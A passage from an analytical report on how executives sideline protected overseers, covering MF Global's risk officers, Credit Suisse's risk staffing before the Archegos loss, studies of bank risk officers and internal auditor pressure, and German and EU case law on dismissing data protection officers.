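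The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The staff said Roseman had reported directly to the board, but he testified that he had reported to the chief executive and presented to the board. If he was right, the change was a smaller demotion that put one person between him and Corzine. He also worked under the new arrangement for only about two months, and the limit did not rise in that time. Stockman, who read the board's November and December minutes when he arrived, testified that they showed Roseman highlighting the risks but did not record any specific concern.

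Politics may also have affected the report's tone, since the majority staff worked for Republicans and Corzine had been a Democratic senator. But the staff interviewed more than 50 people and examined over 243,000 documents. Louis Freeh, the former FBI director whom a court appointed as bankruptcy trustee, also put much of the blame on Corzine, though one of Freeh's tasks was to look for legal claims against the firm's managers. A spokesman for Corzine rejected Freeh's report and blamed trading partners who had not met their obligations to the firm, according to The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global*.

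### Stockman and the rising limit

Stockman's account suggests that the board still had contact with its risk officer. His written testimony, *Statement of Michael G. Stockman* (2012), describes a staff of about 60 and analyses that went to both senior management and the board. At the hearing he insisted that he had access to the directors even though he reported to Abelow. Before meeting Stockman in February 2011, Martin Glynn, a director worried about the European bonds, warned him that he would be under "tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits.

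In early March the board raised the limit to $5.8 billion until the end of the month, with Stockman's support. In his memo to the directors, he called the trade a unique opportunity but estimated that it could require $297 million to $761 million in extra cash. Later that month the board extended the higher limit to September and added $1 billion for Belgian bonds. In June Corzine asked for $8.4 billion. The directors discussed this without management in the room, expressed concern about the exposure, and approved a total of $8.5 billion. Stockman now supported the increase only if the chief financial officer, Henri Steenkamp, made sure that the firm had enough cash for a crisis.

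Stockman changed his mind in July, as European markets worsened. He recommended hedges (trades that would offset part of the risk) and emailed Corzine that he opposed any further increase in the position. By August the net position was about $7.4 billion, four and a half times the firm's equity. That month Stockman told the board that the bonds could require up to $930 million more. Financial Advisor's *Corzine Blamed for Putting MF Global on Path to Disaster* reported Freeh's finding that management ignored Stockman's advice to stop buying and start hedging. The House staff's account is more favorable to the board, which rejected hedging as too expensive but capped the position and let it shrink as bonds matured.

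The bond position was still $6.3 billion in October, when a credit downgrade and a poor earnings report set off a run by customers and lenders. Stockman testified that none of the bonds had defaulted and that those that had matured had paid in full. Roseman's first worry, about default, had therefore not come true by then, but his later worry about cash had.

Stockman seems to have understood his responsibility for cash more narrowly than Roseman did. He believed their remits had been largely the same, and he testified that the chief risk officer had no formal responsibility for managing liquidity risk. Both men measured how much cash the bonds might require, but Roseman treated a possible shortage as a reason to oppose the trade, while Stockman left it to the finance and treasury departments to confirm that the money was there. In June 2011 the firm's internal auditors found that it had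 never set up a formal framework for managing liquidity. One of Stockman's senior staff helped finance and treasury prepare an emergency plan in October, but Stockman did not see the final version until the day before he testified.

The New York Times also reported, according to the forum post *Risk officer lacks authority at MF Global*, that management had deliberately narrowed Stockman's job so that he could not comment on the trades' wider implications for the firm, such as a loss of investor confidence. If so, this limit mattered more than his reporting line to Abelow, because a loss of confidence finally brought the firm down. Yet in his emails and presentations in the summer of 2011, Stockman discussed much more than the price of the bonds.

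### If the board had needed to consent

A rule that only the board could dismiss MF Global's chief risk officer would have required the directors' agreement only for Roseman's dismissal in January. It would not have affected the September and November increases, because the board itself approved them. Corzine could still have hired a search firm, though looking for a successor to someone he could not dismiss might have prompted questions. He could also have moved Roseman under Abelow, unless the rule also covered reporting lines.

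The directors might well have given their approval. Corzine chaired the board, which had twice sided with him when Roseman urged caution, and Stockman testified that the board was among those who interviewed him. The directors therefore probably knew that Corzine wanted a new risk officer and did not stop him. Refusing would also have meant a quarrel with a chief executive whose arrival had lifted the share price by a third within three weeks. Stockman told the staff that, according to a colleague, Corzine told the directors in August 2011 to consider replacing him as chief executive if they had lost confidence in him.

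Even so, the rule would have applied at an important moment. In March 2011, when the board carried out its promised review of the limit, Stockman had been chief risk officer for about five weeks. Roseman would probably have opposed the increase to $5.8 billion. He told committee staff by telephone that the position should not have exceeded $4 billion, according to their briefing memo, the House Financial Services Committee's *Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee Hearing on “The Collapse of MF Global”* (2012). The directors would then have had to overrule him a third time, with more money at stake. But some of them had called his cash scenarios implausible in November, and by March the markets were calm enough for Stockman to find the risk acceptable.

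Another vacancy at MF Global suggests that the board would not have policed such a rule closely. In March 2010, the month it hired Corzine, the board created the post of global head of capital and liquidity risk to warn directors if the firm might run out of cash. Corzine never filled the post, according to Freeh's report as recounted in Gandel (2013), *Corzine ‘sowed the seeds’ of MF Global’s destruction*. Directors told Freeh that they had relied on the assessment of the chief financial officer, Steenkamp. A week before the bankruptcy, Steenkamp assured a rating agency that the firm's capital and liquidity had "never been stronger".

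## Credit Suisse before the Archegos loss: a risk department loses staff and seniority

Credit Suisse's risk department lost much of its experience in the two years before March 2021, when the Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion on one client, Archegos. There is no evidence of a plan to weaken the department, or of a quarrel at the top like the one at MF Global, where the chief executive heard his risk officer's objections and went ahead anyway. The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of directors after more than 80 interviews. Regulators in Britain, Switzerland and the United States announced their own findings two years later.

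### How one client could cost so much

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a private firm that managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It made large bets on a small number of companies, mostly through swaps. Under these contracts, Credit Suisse paid Archegos any gain in a share's price and collected any loss from Archegos. The bank usually bought the shares too, so its gains or losses on them offset the swap payments. If prices fell and Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would bear the loss on the shares.

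Credit Suisse took a deposit, called initial margin, to cover that danger. In 2019 it agreed to cut the standard deposit on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. The deposit also stayed fixed as a position's value rose. If Archegos put down $7.5 million on a $100 million position and the shares doubled, the deposit was then less than 4 percent of the $200 million position. Archegos could withdraw its gains as they built up, so Credit Suisse could not rely on them to cover later losses.

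By March 2021 Archegos's positions at Credit Suisse had grown to about $21 billion, four times those of the next-largest swap client. Late that month several of Archegos's main holdings fell sharply, and it could not pay the $2.8 billion that the bank demanded. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020.

### Fewer people who had done the job before

Two groups watched Archegos. Prime Services Risk belonged to the business that served hedge funds, while Credit Risk Management was independent of that business and set the limits. According to the *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, the credit officers had the power throughout to veto any credit risk they considered unacceptable.

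Credit Suisse had 94 managing directors in its risk function in 2019, and 37 of them had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily. The lawyers who investigated the loss described these departures as part of a wider effort to cut costs. The bank appointed new managing directors, but about 80 percent of them were internal promotions. Below that level, the American team that reviewed hedge funds was so short-staffed that a colleague in Europe compared its work to fighting fires with pails of water while other teams had hoses.

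Headcount understates how much experience the American team of Prime Services Risk lost. The team had nine people in January 2017 and eight in January 2021, but one of its two managing directors and two of its three vice presidents had gone, and two junior associates had arrived. Most of those with senior titles also had less risk experience than their predecessors. One witness called the process "juniorization". The analyst assigned to Archegos covered about 100 clients.

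In February 2020 the head of Prime Services Risk died in an accident. His superiors replaced him with a managing director who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing, had never worked in risk and had looked after Archegos as a client. The new head remained the bank's main contact with Archegos while also deciding how hard to press it for money. The lawyers did not find that his superiors wanted a compliant reviewer, although an executive who did want one might have made the same appointment.

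Several managers also held two jobs. The chief risk officer of the investment bank, who had joined Credit Suisse only in May 2020, was also chief risk officer of the two British subsidiaries that held the Archegos swaps. Separate officers in these roles might have checked each other. The hedge fund business had two co-heads, each with a second post, and neither believed he was responsible for American swap clients.

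### Limits that stayed broken

Credit Suisse measured its exposure to Archegos in two main ways. Potential exposure was an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5 percent of outcomes. Scenario exposure was the estimated loss after a specific shock, such as a 30 percent fall in share prices in developed markets. Archegos was far over the bank's limits on both measures for most of its last year.

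| Date | Measure | Limit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $203 million |
| July 22, 2020 | Share price crash | $250 million | $828 million |
| August 24, 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $528 million |
| September 25, 2020 | Wider market crisis, British subsidiary | $400 million | $799 million |
| February 2, 2021 | Share price crash | $500 million | about $1.4 billion |
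| February 16, 2021 | Potential exposure | $50 million | $529 million |

For 169 days, until early March 2021, the bank's records listed Archegos's breach of its potential exposure limit as needing correction. During that time the bank loosened some of its limits on Archegos, as Lehman Brothers had done with its own limits. From September 2020 the head of Prime Services Risk, with the credit officers' agreement, had Archegos monitored against a crash of 20 percent instead of 30. In October the British subsidiary temporarily raised its limit for Archegos to $900 million, $100 million below the limit for clearing houses and major governments. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that senior risk managers approved this increase on the day they received the proposal, without seeing the drawbacks that British credit officers had listed. In February 2021 the credit officers downgraded Archegos's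 credit rating and at the same time raised its potential exposure limit to $50 million, five times the guideline for the new rating.

The overseers had an honest reason to discount the potential exposure figures. The bank had changed the model behind them in January 2020, and early errors had damaged the staff's confidence in it. The British supervisor considered their doubts unwarranted because the bank confirmed the model's accuracy in February 2021. But one figure in Credit Suisse's report supports their doubts. On March 5, three weeks before the default, the model put potential exposure at about $220,000. The scenario figures were harder to dismiss, and they had shown a serious problem since July.

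Other clients' breaches also stayed open. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits in the investment bank's trading business. The 180 caused by new trading or changes in collateral had been open for an average of 47 days, and the 824 caused by market movements for an average of 100 days. The lawyers thought understaffing was a significant cause of the delays. This suggests general overload more than special protection for Archegos, although the business did fear losing it as a client.

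### Warnings that lost force on the way up

On September 3, 2020, the credit analyst for Archegos wrote to his supervisor that Prime Services Risk no longer had enough staff to be reliable. He said that the colleagues he had trusted to stand up to the business had left, and that the team was "run by a salesperson learning the role". His supervisor agreed, but when they pressed Prime Services Risk, the team assured them that it was making progress. Days later, the business renewed six Archegos swaps for two years at the old margin of 7.5 percent.

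The credit officers then raised Archegos with a new committee, which the bank had created after losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite, that spring. One member told the lawyers that the committee had no "teeth". It discussed Archegos on September 29, set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss the fund again for more than five months.

In February 2021 the credit officers said Archegos should put up about $1 billion more. The head of Prime Services Risk replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". On February 10 he asked Archegos for $750 million, and eight days later he got $500 million. Also on February 10, software engineers at the bank told him that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading to its swaps would require $3 billion more. The lawyers found no evidence that he passed this figure to the credit officers, who could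 not see individual positions in their own system and depended on his team for such analysis. The committee met again on March 8 and decided to request $250 million if talks about a new margin system made no progress.

Between March 11 and 19 the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its accumulated gains, and both groups of overseers approved the payments. Paul, Weiss thought the bank was required by contract to pay, though the bank could have demanded a larger deposit with three days' notice. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, found no sign that the bank had checked whether it could withhold the money or offset it against new collateral, according to finews.asia's *Archegos Probe Reveals Full Extent of CS Failure*.

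The bank's overall chief risk officer, Lara Warner, recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of March 24, after it had told the bank that it could not pay. Archegos had appeared once in the papers for the full board, on page 47 of an appendix.

Nobody had to overrule the risk department to produce this result, because its senior members never insisted. They sometimes even argued the client's case. For example, the request for the $900 million limit included a warning that suddenly demanding more margin could damage the relationship. In the same period, Credit Suisse did overrule its risk staff on a loan to the financier Lex Greensill. According to *Finma*, an article by finews.asia, the responsible risk manager identified a number of risks, and a senior manager overruled the internal recommendation to refuse the loan. Investigators can trace that kind of override to one person.

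### The rules, and Warner's departure

Unlike the risk officers at Lehman and MF Global, Warner worked under rules that gave the board a say in her removal. Under Swiss company law, only the board of directors can appoint or dismiss top managers, and Warner was one of them as a member of the executive board. FINMA also required large banks to keep risk control independent of the units that earned revenue. In Britain, a rule based on a 2013 European directive barred the bank's subsidiaries from removing their head of risk without the board's approval and required them to give the risk function enough authority and resources. American rules required the bank's US chief risk officer to report directly to a risk committee.

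The requirements for board consent protected only the head of the risk department, so the bank could remove more than a third of the other managing directors without the indirect moves that a protected overseer might face. Warner had been chief risk officer since early 2019, so most or all of the departures took place while she ran the department. They may have resulted from her own choices, a budget she had to accept, or both. In 2020 the bank had also put compliance under her, combining two oversight jobs.

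On April 6, 2021, eleven days after the default, Credit Suisse announced that Warner and the head of the investment bank were stepping down. It then appointed separate interim heads for risk and compliance. The consent rule did not prevent this, because the board itself wanted a change after a huge loss. Nothing suggests that anyone had sidelined Warner because she was hard to dismiss, so the case does not test the substitution argument.

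### Incompetence, intent and the effect of the cuts

Paul, Weiss concluded that the staff who dealt with Archegos had not committed fraud, broken the law or "acted with ill intent". But it questioned their competence, because they had the information they needed and failed to act on it. The bank punished 23 people, nine of whom lost their jobs, and imposed penalties of about $70 million.

The board commissioned this review, and the directors stood to benefit from a finding that the warnings had never reached them. A Risk.net article, *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, noted that the lawyers had not discussed American rules requiring a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports. FINMA's *Archegos* (2023) describes serious and systematic violations of financial market law and the opening of proceedings against a former manager. The British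 supervisor fined the two subsidiaries £87 million, and the Federal Reserve Board (2023) fined UBS, which had since taken over Credit Suisse, $268.5 million. The British findings partly relied on the Paul, Weiss report, however, so the two do not fully corroborate each other. The conclusion about intent concerned the handling of Archegos and does not establish why 37 managing directors left.

How much the cuts contributed to the loss is uncertain. Reviewers at Credit Suisse had been deferential before 2019. In October 2018, financial crime staff decided to suspend the relationship with Archegos over Hwang's history of insider trading, but they held off after the business objected, and the American team approved the client four days after the decision. Priorities also mattered. In the roughly six months before the default, the bank moved only four clients to a margin system that adjusted to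 market prices. It moved 195 in the 90 days after the default. Other banks also lost heavily on Archegos, and Nomura lost about $2.9 billion. But Paul, Weiss judged that the smaller and less experienced staff lacked the knowledge or standing to resist pressure from the business and its clients, and the analyst had made the same complaint six months before the default.

The department became less able to stop bad decisions when it lost experienced people, whatever the motive for the cuts. A rule against deliberately weakening oversight would probably have missed this case, because investigators with access to more than 10 million documents and other records did not report that anyone meant to weaken it. The rule would be equally hard to apply to an AI developer that fails to give a safety team the compute it promised, as happened at OpenAI.

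The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British supervisor, fined the subsidiaries for failing to act with skill, care and prudence and for lacking effective risk management, neither of which required it to prove a motive. But people can disagree about what meets such a standard, and it can be applied too late. The Authority had told the subsidiaries in 2019 that they needed stronger risk controls over trades arranged abroad, and in 2020 that they still had significant work to do. The internal auditors gave a more specific warning five months before Archegos defaulted, when they reported 1,004 open breaches.

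## What studies of banks and auditors have measured

Investigators examined the risk departments of Lehman, MF Global and Credit Suisse because those firms had lost so much money. A bank that ignores its chief risk officer and makes a profit doesn't get the same scrutiny, so these cases cannot show whether banks with weak risk officers generally do worse. Economists have tried to find out by comparing many banks, including some that came through 2008 in good shape. Surveys of internal auditors, who check their own organization's controls and records, add evidence on how executives treat employees with unwelcome findings.

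### An index of risk departments

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They used annual reports and other filings to collect six facts about each company for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee responsible for risk: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

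The pay ratio is meant to measure the risk officer's influence. If a chief executive receives $5 million in total and the risk officer receives $1.5 million before stock and options, the ratio is 0.30, close to the average in the study. But companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. For a risk officer outside that group, Ellul and Yerramilli took the ratio for the fifth-highest-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point. Risk officers made the top five in only about a fifth of the observations, so most of the ratios are estimates, and many are probably too high.

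Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six facts into an index using principal component analysis, a method that gives more weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. They compared the index with each company's tail risk, which is the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent across the whole sample.

Companies with stronger risk departments in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis. Those scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of risk department strength had about 11 percent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, tail risk was 5 to 13 percent lower, depending on the method. For an average company, this modest difference would mean a fall of 4.1 to 4.4 percent on a bad day instead of 4.7 percent. The crisis results for tail risk and share returns also held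 when Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment firms, including Lehman, Credit Suisse and MF Global.

In normal years, a higher index was not associated with higher share returns. Shareholders who looked only at returns would therefore have had little reason to object if executives weakened the risk department.

### Did the risk officers cause the difference?

A cautious bank may take few risks and also pay its risk officer well, even if the officer has little effect on how much risk it takes. Bias in the other direction is also possible, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to manage them.

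To try to rule out these explanations, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each year's tail risk with the previous year's index, so that the measure of the risk department's strength came from before the tail risk. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a cautious culture. In another test, they accounted for the company's tail risk in the two preceding years.

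None of this fully rules out the possibility that a bank became more cautious and therefore both strengthened its risk department and cut its risks. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrument, a variable that should affect a bank's risk only through its risk department. Many banks had strengthened their risk departments after Russia's financial crisis in 1998. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli calculated the average improvement between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, and used it to predict the strength of the bank's own risk department in later years. A bank's own growing caution could not have caused the improvement at the other banks, and higher predicted strength was still associated with lower tail risk.

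The instrument has a weakness, however. Ellul and Yerramilli attribute part of the improvement to a 1999 law that let banks enter new lines of business. Banks of similar size may have responded to the law in similar ways that went beyond improving their risk departments. Ellul and Yerramilli also find that the banks with the worst losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did, which also suggests that culture matters. They conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole relationship.

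The evidence is weaker still for the risk officer's personal standing. Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with two separate measures, the officer's pay ratio and the quality of the board committee. Committee quality mainly accounted for the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis. Over the longer period, banks with a higher pay ratio had lower tail risk. But when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a statistically significant link to tail risk.

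The index's six components also leave out much of what happened in the cases described so far, such as an executive committee raising a limit over the risk officer's objection, or the loss of experienced staff below the top post.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. They collected data on 372 American banks, but had this information for only 85, mostly larger ones. They measured each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008, when shares in the 85 banks lost 26 percent on average.

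Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than banks in neither reporting group, after adjustment for size, capital and other characteristics. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Profits showed the same pattern. Whether the risk officer sat on the bank's executive board made no significant difference.

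Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could change the results. The combined gap of about 52 points is twice the average loss, which is hard to believe as the effect of a reporting line alone. The seven banks probably also differed from the six in ways that the adjustments did not capture. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that they had no valid instrument to deal with it. Their study also compared different banks at one time, so it cannot show what happens when a firm moves an existing risk officer to a new reporting line, as MF Global did.

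Among the 85 banks, those with a risk committee tended to have lower returns, but returns were higher when the committee met more often. In the main estimates, having a committee was associated with higher returns only if it met more than about seven times a year. Perhaps some banks set up a committee for appearances and seldom convened it, although a troubled bank might also have called more meetings.

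### Banks that had to appoint a risk officer

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study comparing banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. Both groups were subject to the rest of the law, so its other provisions should not have distorted the comparison much. For the committees, the study also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

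The economists ran 120 versions of their tests on data from 2005 to 2018. The required change was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent of the tests and significantly higher risk in 14 percent. The other 83 percent showed no significant effect. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, so the tests give no evidence that the requirement made banks safer.

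*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have attributed the improvement to the new committees and risk officers when it had other causes.

The two American findings can both be right. Dodd-Frank required some banks to create the post of risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much importance banks had chosen to give it. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it can pay the officer little and ignore the advice. But another explanation fits equally well, which is that cautious banks choose strong risk officers and would have been safe without them. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of the research, notes that the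 limited evidence suggests a risk department's strength comes from the bank's overall governance.

Too few banks in the Dodd-Frank study had assets close to $50 billion for the economists to run the threshold comparison for risk officers. Most banks also made the required changes in a period without a banking crisis. If risk officers are valuable mainly because they prevent rare disasters, as the stronger results for 2007 and 2008 suggest, data that end in 2018 could easily fail to show that value.

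### What happens to auditors who refuse

Bank studies rely on public filings, which seldom reveal whether executives have stopped inviting someone to meetings, but researchers can ask about such treatment in surveys. In 2015 Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, published a survey of 494 chief audit executives, the heads of internal audit departments, in North America. About 55 percent said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). Some 49 percent had received instructions to stay out of high-risk areas, and 32 percent had received instructions to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

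Some of these auditors reported cuts to their staff or budget that they perceived as tacit pressure, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (2015). Miller's slides about the research also list restricted access to information, refused requests for resources, and auditors whom management had "restructured out" of the company. One audit chief lost access to important executive meetings after ignoring an executive and taking an issue to the board. The slides do not give percentages for these penalties.

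In *Ethics and Pressure*, Rittenberg analyzed a larger survey, conducted in early 2015, of internal auditors of all ranks in 166 countries. Of about 10,000 who responded to the question, 23 percent said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and 11 percent preferred not to answer. Among chief audit executives the first figure was 29 percent, far below the 55 percent in the North American survey. The two surveys
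covered different populations and used different questions, and an auditor who remembers an order to "modify" a finding may not consider the change significant. Some of the orders may also have been reasonable, because auditors and managers can honestly disagree about the facts.

Auditors also reported what had happened to them or their teams when they stood their ground:

| Consequence | Share reporting it |
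|---|---|
| Exclusion from meetings | 33% |
| Loss of opportunities | 18% |
| Budget cuts | 4% |
| Demotion | 1% |
| Pay cut | 1% |
| Other | 13% |

The most common penalty was therefore one that an executive can impose without anyone's approval and without leaving much of a record. This fits the substitution argument's premise that executives have easier measures than dismissal. The results include dismissal only among the "other" answers, along with job elimination, outsourcing of the audit department and refused requests for staff. Rittenberg does not state how many people answered this question, and an auditor may mistake a missed invitation for punishment.

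Rittenberg reports that a board or one of its committees had the final say in appointing 65 percent of chief audit executives. In North America, however, management formally evaluated 61 percent of them, much as Lehman's business heads appraised its chief risk officer. Among chief audit executives who had been pressured to change a finding, 12 percent named the board as a source and 6 percent named the audit committee. A rule requiring the board's consent to a dismissal would protect those auditors less than it appears to.

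A newer survey measured retaliation more directly. King (2022), in *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’*, reports that 14 percent of internal auditors polled at an Australian professional conference had faced sanctions ranging from bullying by peers to denial of promotion to dismissal for an unfavorable report. Conference attendees may not be typical, and some auditors who had lost their jobs had presumably left the profession and so were not polled.

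Audit departments also lose staff for ordinary reasons. In a North American survey of 373 internal auditors, 18 percent said their staff had shrunk in 2025, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*. That was up from 11 percent the year before and close to the 19 percent recorded in 2009. Budgets were tight across many industries, so a staff cut alone is poor evidence of retaliation.

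### The missing comparison

None of these studies recorded whether an overseer had dismissal protection. They therefore cannot test the substitution argument.

The Dodd-Frank study suggests how researchers could test whether executives sideline protected overseers instead of dismissing them. They would survey overseers before and after a rule protected some of them, and compare that group with overseers the rule didn't cover. The survey would ask about dismissals, reassignments, lost staff, missed meetings and decisions made without them. If sidelining became more common only in the newly protected group while dismissals fell, that would be good evidence of substitution. The researchers would also have to follow overseers who left, because protected overseers who stay in the job have more time to experience sidelining, and more opportunity to report it, than those dismissed after the first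 argument.

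## Offices with legal tenure: a German data protection officer, a Hungarian commissioner and US inspectors general

Companies and governments have also reorganized the jobs of overseers whom the law protected from dismissal. Some of those overseers went to court. The judgments include the rule that protected the overseer, the reason the employer gave, and a ruling on whether that reason was good enough, all of which the bank studies and auditor surveys lacked.

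### A German company outsources data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. The officer advises and reports but cannot block decisions. An employer may not instruct the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer is also entitled to resources and to report directly to top management.

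German law goes further than the EU rule, which forbids dismissal only for improper reasons. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (Federal Labour Court) order *2 AZR 225/20 (A)* (2020) explains that a company required to have a data protection officer needs just cause either to remove the officer from the post or to end the officer's employment. The protection of the employment continues for a year after the officer leaves the post. Just cause means facts so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to keep the employee even until the end of a normal notice period. The employer must act within two weeks of learning those facts, so it cannot save them for later use.

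Leistritz AG, a company with at least 50 employees, hired a woman identified as LH in the EU judgment to lead its legal team from January 15, 2018. On February 1 she also became its data protection officer. In late June the company decided to abolish her team leader position, hand most legal work to an outside law firm and hire an outside data protection officer. It gave her notice on July 13, two days before she would have completed six months. Ordinary German dismissal law protects employees only after six months, so she would have had little basis to challenge the dismissal if she had not also been the data protection officer.

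LH told the courts that on July 5, days before the letter, the company refused her entry to the building, then told her that it was dismissing her and that she should hand over her work. She handed over the legal and compliance work but not data protection, because nobody had formally removed her from that post. The courts rejected Leistritz's later claim against her for €7,600 over two failed handover meetings, one on a day when she was ill and the other during her approved vacation.

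### Why restructuring was not just cause

LH won in the local labour court in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020. The lower court reasoned that an employer may choose between an employee and an outside firm when it first fills the post, but that if it could remove an existing officer by making that choice again, the protection would last only as long as the employer wanted. In Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg's *2 Sa 274/19* (2020), the regional appeal court agreed that organizational, financial or personnel policy reasons for switching to an outside officer do not count as just cause. The rule went back to a 2011 decision of the Federal Labour Court.

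Leistritz said it removed LH because data protection carried high legal risks and urgently needed a more professional approach, not because of how she had done the job. The appeal judges pointed out that the GDPR dated from 2016 and that everyone had known since then that it would apply from May 2018, so the risks were the same when the company appointed her. If it now needed someone more professional, they reasoned, it must have thought she was not professional enough, which contradicted its claim that her work was irrelevant. The company also had not explained why it could not give her more time for data protection, especially since it was taking away her other duties. The judges concluded that the removal was at least partly about how she did the job, so it broke the EU rule as well as the German one.

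This is a useful way to test a reorganization because it doesn't require secret emails as evidence. But the judges' inference leaves little room for a company that honestly underestimates a new law in January and regrets it in June. The parties argued about LH's contract and the handover, and neither side described a use of data that she had opposed. The case establishes that the company gave an inadequate reason, but it is weaker evidence that the company wanted less scrutiny.

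LH's victory in the lower courts was also incomplete. The courts declared that she was still the data protection officer and ordered Leistritz to employ her as legal team leader until the case was over. But the first court saw no legal basis for ordering the company to let her work as data protection officer in the meantime, and that point was not part of the appeal. The company said an outside firm had been doing the work since July 15, 2018. The case continued until August 2022, and in those four years no court order gave LH back her duties as data protection officer, despite her strong legal claim to the post.

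### The question for the EU court

Leistritz's best argument was that Germany had no power to add a stricter rule to the GDPR, which was meant to harmonize data protection law across the EU and prohibits only dismissals connected with the officer's work. Under the German rule, the company argued, even a part-time officer would be safe from redundancy for life. Some German legal scholars agreed that the rule was invalid, warning that it put employers under economic pressure to keep an officer permanently. The Federal Labour Court was unsure and asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR prevented a country from requiring just cause for dismissals unrelated to the officer's tasks.

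In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that member states may protect a data protection officer's job more strictly than the EU rule does. The EU rule exists to keep the officer independent and does not regulate the whole employment relationship, and job security in general is a matter of social policy, where member states may go further. But a national rule must not force an employer to keep an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job properly. The court read the EU rule to cover any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, as long as the decision relates to the officer's tasks. On that reading, the rule could also cover a demotion or the loss of staff.

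In August 2022 the Federal Labour Court ruled for LH. According to Niemann and Wypych's *BAG follows ECJ ruling*, the judges found the company's account of the restructuring too general to make her continued employment unacceptable. They did not rule out restructuring as just cause, and dismissal might be possible if an employer had no work for a former officer and would have to pay the person for years. Leistritz could not have used that exception because it had given ordinary notice, and under the court's headnotes in Betriebs-Berater (2022), a just cause cannot make a dismissal of the wrong type valid. The headnotes also record that the court considered the burden on the employer's freedom to run its business proportionate.

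The 2022 rulings concerned the officer's employment, which left some doubt about whether the separate rule on removal from the post was also compatible with EU law. The Bundesarbeitsgericht settled the question in *9 AZR 621/19* (2023), holding that it was. On the same day, the court found that another company had just cause to remove a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees, because the two roles conflicted.

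Employers can still avoid the German protection when they choose whom to appoint. Niemann and Wypych, who advise companies, write that a temporary appointment or an outside officer is probably the safest choice for a company that wants flexibility. An outside officer keeps the EU protection against dismissal for doing the job, but is not an employee whose job German law protects. The substitution argument assumes that the executive sidelines an overseer already in post, whereas here the employer would respond to the rule by choosing an overseer with less protection.

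### Does abolishing a post count as removal?

Leistritz still had to have a data protection officer, so it was replacing the person and keeping the post. A protected overseer is in a weaker position if the post disappears. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of an officer whose employer had merged with another organization. Moos reports in *Function of an internal data protection official ends with company merger* that the officer's function ended with the merger, although the officer's position had otherwise become stronger under German law. The court distinguished the appointment as officer from the employment contract, so an officer can lose the function and remain an employee (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2010).

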